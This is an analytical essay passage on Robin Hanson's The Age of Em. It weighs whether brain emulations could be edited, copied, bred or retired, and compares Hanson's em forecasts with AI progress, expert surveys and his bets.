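Some of Hanson's forecasts would hold even if ems could be edited. He expects that once engineers have scanned 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs, and found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. This is largely because copying is cheap, so a firm can train one em and make a million workers from it. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, finds the economic argument fairly robust whether the workers are ems or some other AI, because in both cases money can buy labour almost directly.

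Hanson's forecasts about marriage, religion, ageing and trust between copies are more vulnerable. He bases them on what social scientists know about people, so they hold only while ems have recognisably human minds.

In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall. If the analysis were useful only when those assumptions held, these figures would fit a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. This estimate is rough because both figures are minimums.

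Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, thought Hanson had done too little to show that emulation was plausible. He also suggested looking for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would radically change the outcome. Good candidates are the assumptions about how much detail a cell model needs and how the brain is organised.

### Four kinds of brain

In this table, cells are "simple" if a model can leave out most of their molecular detail, even if there are thousands of cell types.

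| Cells | Organisation of the brain | Likely result | Closest to the view of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Tangled | Engineers can copy people but hardly edit them, as in *The Age of Em* | Hanson |
| Simple | Modular, with few mechanisms | Engineers copy people and soon edit them | Smigrodzki |
| Complicated | Few mechanisms | Researchers understand the brain before they can copy one | Byrnes |
| Complicated | Many mechanisms | Emulation is far off | Jones |

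If cells are simple and the brain is modular, the first ems would be much like Hanson's, but competition would soon replace them with partial minds. Suppose an engineer found that a lawyer em could do its job without half of its simulated brain. The trimmed em would cost about half as much to run. Since Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware, trimmed lawyers could eventually work for less than a whole lawyer's hardware costs.

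If cells are complicated but the brain has few mechanisms, researchers who understood those mechanisms could build a brain-like AI without scanning anyone. Byrnes expects that any period with uploads but no other brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most, barring something strange such as a coup by the uploads. That could still be long enough for Hanson's scenario, because he expects the whole em era to last only a year or two by the calendar. A typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, so it would live through centuries in that time. The bigger problem for his scenario is that people would understand these ems from the start and could begin redesigning them immediately.

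In the last case, nobody makes an em for a very long time, and the book's forecasts apply to a world that some other technology has probably already transformed.

The table leaves out some combinations. For example, a brain might have simple cells and few mechanisms but still be tangled, as a trained neural network is. Researchers who knew its principles could grow new minds from scratch, but they couldn't easily take apart an adult one. In that case, Hanson would be right that engineers can't simplify a scanned lawyer's brain, and Smigrodzki would be right that AI comes first.

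### Making a generic em

A firm that wanted flexible workers would find a generic em very useful, because it would already have adult abilities such as speech and common sense. Hanson doesn't expect anyone to make one. He thinks the first people scanned will be at the peak of their careers, and that later ones will be younger people, who learn better. A young person's brain is the closest a firm could get to a generic em without editing.

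Hanson's comparison with dozens of old financial programs shows why the editing is hard. One program might assume a 360-day year, another might round each payment down, and a third might contain a correction for a branch that closed long ago. An engineer with only the object code would struggle to tell which instructions implement an accounting rule and which deal with an obsolete printer, because both look like arithmetic. Removing the wrong one might cause a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year.

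Smigrodzki proposed starting with a particular em, protecting its most important personal memories and attitudes, and discarding the rest. An engineer could read the state of every cell in the em, which nobody can do in a living brain, but wouldn't learn from a synapse's strength which memories depend on it.

Suppose a brain region stores 10,000 memories, and each depends on a random 1 per cent of its synapses. Each synapse then contributes to about 100 memories. If an engineer erased one memory by resetting its synapses, about 1 per cent of the synapses behind every other memory would also be reset, which might do little harm. Erasing ten memories would reset nearly 10 per cent, and erasing 100 would reset about 63 per cent. Erasing 9,000 to keep the other 1,000 would reset practically all the synapses those 1,000 depend on.

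If every memory had its own synapses, erasing 9,000 memories would leave the others intact. Real brains are probably somewhere between that and all memories sharing the same synapses, with related memories sharing more than unrelated ones. So it might be possible to remove one painful memory long before anyone could make a generic em.

Ems would have one advantage over old financial software that neither man raised in the 2016 exchange. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. By comparing two copies, an engineer could see which synapses changed while an em learned something, and then try to reverse those changes. Programmers with a record of every edit to their code can undo an edit this way, and it works well unless later edits build on that one. An em's later learning would often build on what it learned earlier. There would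 also be no record of changes from before the scan, when the person learned nearly everything the em would know at first.

### Software rot and the retirement of ems

Hanson asked Smigrodzki whether he believed in "software rot", the tendency of programs to become harder to change after people have patched them for many years. Each patch relies on details of the earlier ones, until nobody can alter anything without causing a fault elsewhere. The usual treatment is refactoring, or reorganising the code without changing what it does. Hanson said this was very hard and had only limited success, and he expected rejuvenating an em to be hard for the same reason. Smigrodzki's answer included his proposal to "flush away cruft".

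In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that all complex adaptive systems, including brains, become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. He expects ems to become less competitive than younger ems within a few centuries of subjective time, and then retire. Retirement could be cheap, because an em that runs very slowly needs little hardware.

This forecast is hard to check, since nobody has observed a healthy 200-year-old brain. Mental decline in old age comes partly from ageing tissue, which engineers might leave out of an em, and partly from decades of learning, which they would have to copy. If most of the decline comes from tissue, ems might stay flexible for much longer than Hanson expects.

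There is also some tension with his theory that brains are better organised than software. He says the brain's older evolved systems show little sign of rot. Both claims could be true if natural selection had millions of years to reorganise inherited circuits, but nothing comparable reorganises what one person learns in a lifetime. The brainstem would then last indefinitely while the lawyer's knowledge of contracts decayed.

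Rot would end careers, but it wouldn't do much damage to the economy. A firm could replace an inflexible em with a copy saved when the em was younger. The copy would lack everything the older em had learned since, and its knowledge of the world might be outdated. But the world would change slowly for a typical em. At a thousand times human speed, an em lives about 83 years in a calendar month. If the economy doubles every month, the copy could have a full career before its training became badly out of date.

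If Smigrodzki were right about discarding cruft, ems wouldn't have to retire. The most experienced ones could keep their skills and recover their flexibility, which would leave fewer openings for younger ems and for anyone scanned later. Hanson's forecast of a steady turnover of workers therefore depends on cruft being hard to remove from brains.

### Changing ems by trial and error

Hanson and Smigrodzki mostly argued about whether people could understand brains well enough to edit them. Some critics think people would change ems a great deal even without understanding brains well. In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) compares tweaking an em to changing the background colour of a web page, which someone who doesn't know HTML can usually do by trying things until one works.

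Experimenters would run a controlled trial. They would make thousands of copies of an em, apply a tweak to some of them, compare the results, and use a saved copy to restore any that died. Many tweaks could imitate psychiatric drugs, but act on one small brain region and have no side effects on a body.

Such trials could detect much smaller effects than trials on people. Suppose a tweak raises output by 1 per cent, and output varies between workers by about 20 per cent. A trial on people would need about 6,300 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Copies of one em start out identical, so their output might vary by only 5 per cent, and then about 400 copies per group would be enough.

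Alexander worries most about tweaks such as a simulated stimulant that acts only on the parts of the brain that matter for concentration, and direct control of the brain's reward system. An employer could use the second to make an em want nothing except its current task. He expects ems to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", working in an economy that no longer serves anyone's purposes. Sandberg, citing Alexander, agrees that the em era might soon turn into something far more radical.

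Readers on a discussion forum suggested breeding ems. Engineers would copy an em with random variations, keep the copies that performed best and repeat the process. The readers pointed out that people can function with damaged brains, and even with one hemisphere, so an em might survive many random changes.

A tangled brain would make this slower. If engineers can switch 20 tweaks on or off, and each tweak has the same effect regardless of the others, they can find the best combination in 20 trials. If the effect of each tweak depends on all the others, they have to consider 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Tangling also explains how Hanson can allow 1,000 useful tweaks and still call them limited. A thousand tweaks that combined freely would give engineers enormous control over an em, but in a tangled brain many of them would interfere with one another.

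But slower change is still possible. The less modular networks in Clune and colleagues' simulation did adapt to a new task, though slowly, and Thompson's circuit recovered with further evolution after he moved it to another part of the chip. The human brain also evolved without anyone understanding it, so a tangled structure is a much greater obstacle to a designer, who needs to understand it, than to a process that keeps whatever works.

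Breeding ems could take little calendar time. An em running a thousand times faster than a person lives ten years in under four days, so experimenters could quickly find out whether a tweak caused damage that takes years to appear. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed, so a faster trial would cost about the same for each year the em lived through. The total could still be very high, since each generation would require many copies to live for years.

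Hanson accepts that some tweaks will be powerful, and suggests that ems may suppress their sexuality with changes that act like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. According to one of the forum readers, he argues in the book that random changes to a brain would nearly all be harmful, and that people wouldn't understand brains well enough to choose better ones. The reader, who had also talked to him, reported that Hanson wasn't very confident that such methods would fail to raise ems' intelligence, but doubted that any gains would greatly change em society.

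People often tolerate brain injuries, but this doesn't show that random changes would improve anyone. Hanson also has a better argument than the fragility of brains. He expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, or about one person in eight million today. A change that helps an average worker might do nothing for someone so exceptional, just as a tip that helps a beginner at tennis rarely helps a champion.

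In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander accepted nearly all the claims within the book's main focus. He said they disagreed about side issues on which he claimed less expertise, including how likely the scenario was. Hanson understates the disagreement, because if employers can control what ems want soon after the first ones arrive, the book's forecasts about ems' marriages and holidays are wrong even if the rest of the scenario comes true.

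Firms could also change the em population by choosing whom to emulate, without editing any brains. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, predicts that people will choose "robot-like humans" to emulate, so ems will differ only modestly from other AI, and he thinks it silly to discuss their love lives. Selection would work equally well with a tangled brain, since a firm needs only to see who works hardest. But choosing among existing people can't produce a mind outside the human range. Hanson also expects the most productive ems to be married and religious more often than people are now, because he thinks those traits go with productivity. If he is right, selection alone wouldn't make ems as inhuman as Caplan expects.

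### A copy that nobody can read

Hanson treats the difficulty of editing ems mainly as a fact about their economy, while Byrnes sees it as a safety feature because he fears reckless experiments on ems. Byrnes's ideal upload is an unreadable "binary blob" that mostly breaks if anyone changes random bits. People could still run many copies of it at high speed and give them plenty of time to work out how to build safe AI.

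A readable upload could do the same work, but somebody might also replace all its normal drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes accepts that a secret project with good internal controls might avoid such experiments. But he thinks the method would be hard to keep secret for long, and that somebody would try the experiments once it was public. So he thinks the features that would make an em more useful to a customer would also make it less safe.

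Even the unreadable copy may be less safe than Byrnes hopes, because an unreadable format would protect an em from deliberate redesign much better than from crude interference. Flipping random bits in a program can crash it, but a brain tolerates small errors in the strengths of its synapses, which are imprecise anyway. It also tolerates many drugs, so an employer could try Alexander's simulated stimulants on an em without being able to read any of it.

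### Which comes first

Hanson based his forecast for ordinary AI on informal conversations with experienced researchers. He asked how far their own fields had come towards human abilities in the past 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, AI would take 200 to 400 years to reach human abilities. He expected ems within roughly a century, when AI would be 25 to 50 per cent of the way. This matches his assumption that AI will be less than halfway there by then.

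Ems would then speed up the economy, and AI progress with it. In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson assumed that AI would take three centuries and that progress follows the size of the economy. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries would bring 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months. But a typical em would experience at least ten centuries in that time, which Hanson considers long enough to be an age worth studying.

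Alexander objected that this method was unfair. Hanson set aside published surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, and relied on his own conversations. But for the date of the first ems, he cited a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, no neuroscientists. Alexander also noted that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological equivalent. They made cars without copying muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings.

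Another reviewer, Calum Chace, called Hanson dogmatic for insisting that AI would produce little of interest before uploading arrived. Hanson answered in *Chace on Age of Em* that judging one event more likely to come first is no more dogmatic than judging the opposite. That is true, but it doesn't support his judgment that uploading is more likely to come first.

Hanson bet Joshua Fox, at even odds, that the first kind of artificial general intelligence to control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computing power, would be closely based on emulations. The loser owes the winner whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund at the time of the bet is then worth. In borderline cases, they will ask whether the winning AI is closer to an emulation of one brain's cell connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals.

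Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have now surveyed the neuroscientists whom Alexander wanted Hanson to consult. Their median estimate for the first human emulation was about 2125, close to what Hanson said in 2016. His forecast for ems still looks reasonable, although the neuroscientists were far from sure that emulation from a preserved brain would work at all.

Hanson's forecast for AI looks much too slow. In September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. There is no agreed way to measure "halfway to human level", but such a system is hard to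 reconcile with centuries of work remaining.

Even fairly cautious forecasters now expect AI to arrive before human ems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, 75 years before the neuroscientists' median date for a human em.

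Hanson also has a bet with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett on whether ems will come before artificial general intelligence built without copying a brain. Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In a copy of the page from about September 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning. They gave him a 1 per cent chance on another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. He evidently lost that bet, since Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2024 at $6 billion.

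By 2026 Hanson was using language models regularly. In a comment in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #170*, he compared them to research assistants who sit next to a professor all the time. He said they "can't be trusted on their own" but produce decent first efforts and feedback. This view is much more favorable than his old bet on GPT revenue would suggest, but the comment doesn't show whether he still expects ems to come first.

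### What AI's lead does to the scenario

If AI reaches human level before ems exist, Hanson's third assumption is false and firms have much less reason to create ems. They would do so only if ems did some job better or more cheaply than AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that ems probably never will, at least for cognitive work. People might still make ems to survive death or to study the brain, but a few thousand ems living on savings wouldn't be the society Hanson describes.

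AI's lead also weakens Hanson's second assumption, that engineers will hardly be able to edit ems because people will still understand brains poorly. If AI systems as capable as human scientists exist for decades before the first em, brains may no longer be poorly understood. AI could also make emulation possible sooner than the neuroscientists expect, but that AI could already do most of the jobs Hanson had in mind for ems.

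This is strong evidence against the timing of the scenario but much weaker evidence about the brain, because every row of the table is compatible with AI arriving first. The success of fairly simple learning methods slightly favours Smigrodzki's view, but it isn't direct evidence about whether engineers could remove a memory from an em.

The answer bears on Hanson's reason for expecting ems. He argued that complex adapted systems, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, are very hard to create from scratch and easier to adapt than to replace. The world economy is adapted to many details of human minds. He therefore expected new kinds of mind to do best if they could inherit most of that detail "wholesale", which he took to mean copying brains.

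Judging by language models, Hanson was partly right that machines would inherit what people know, but wrong about how. Designers trained general algorithms on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models picked up much of what people know about contracts, jokes and office politics without anyone coding it by hand or scanning a brain. Under the terms of Hanson's bet with Fox, these models still count as the other side's kind of AI.
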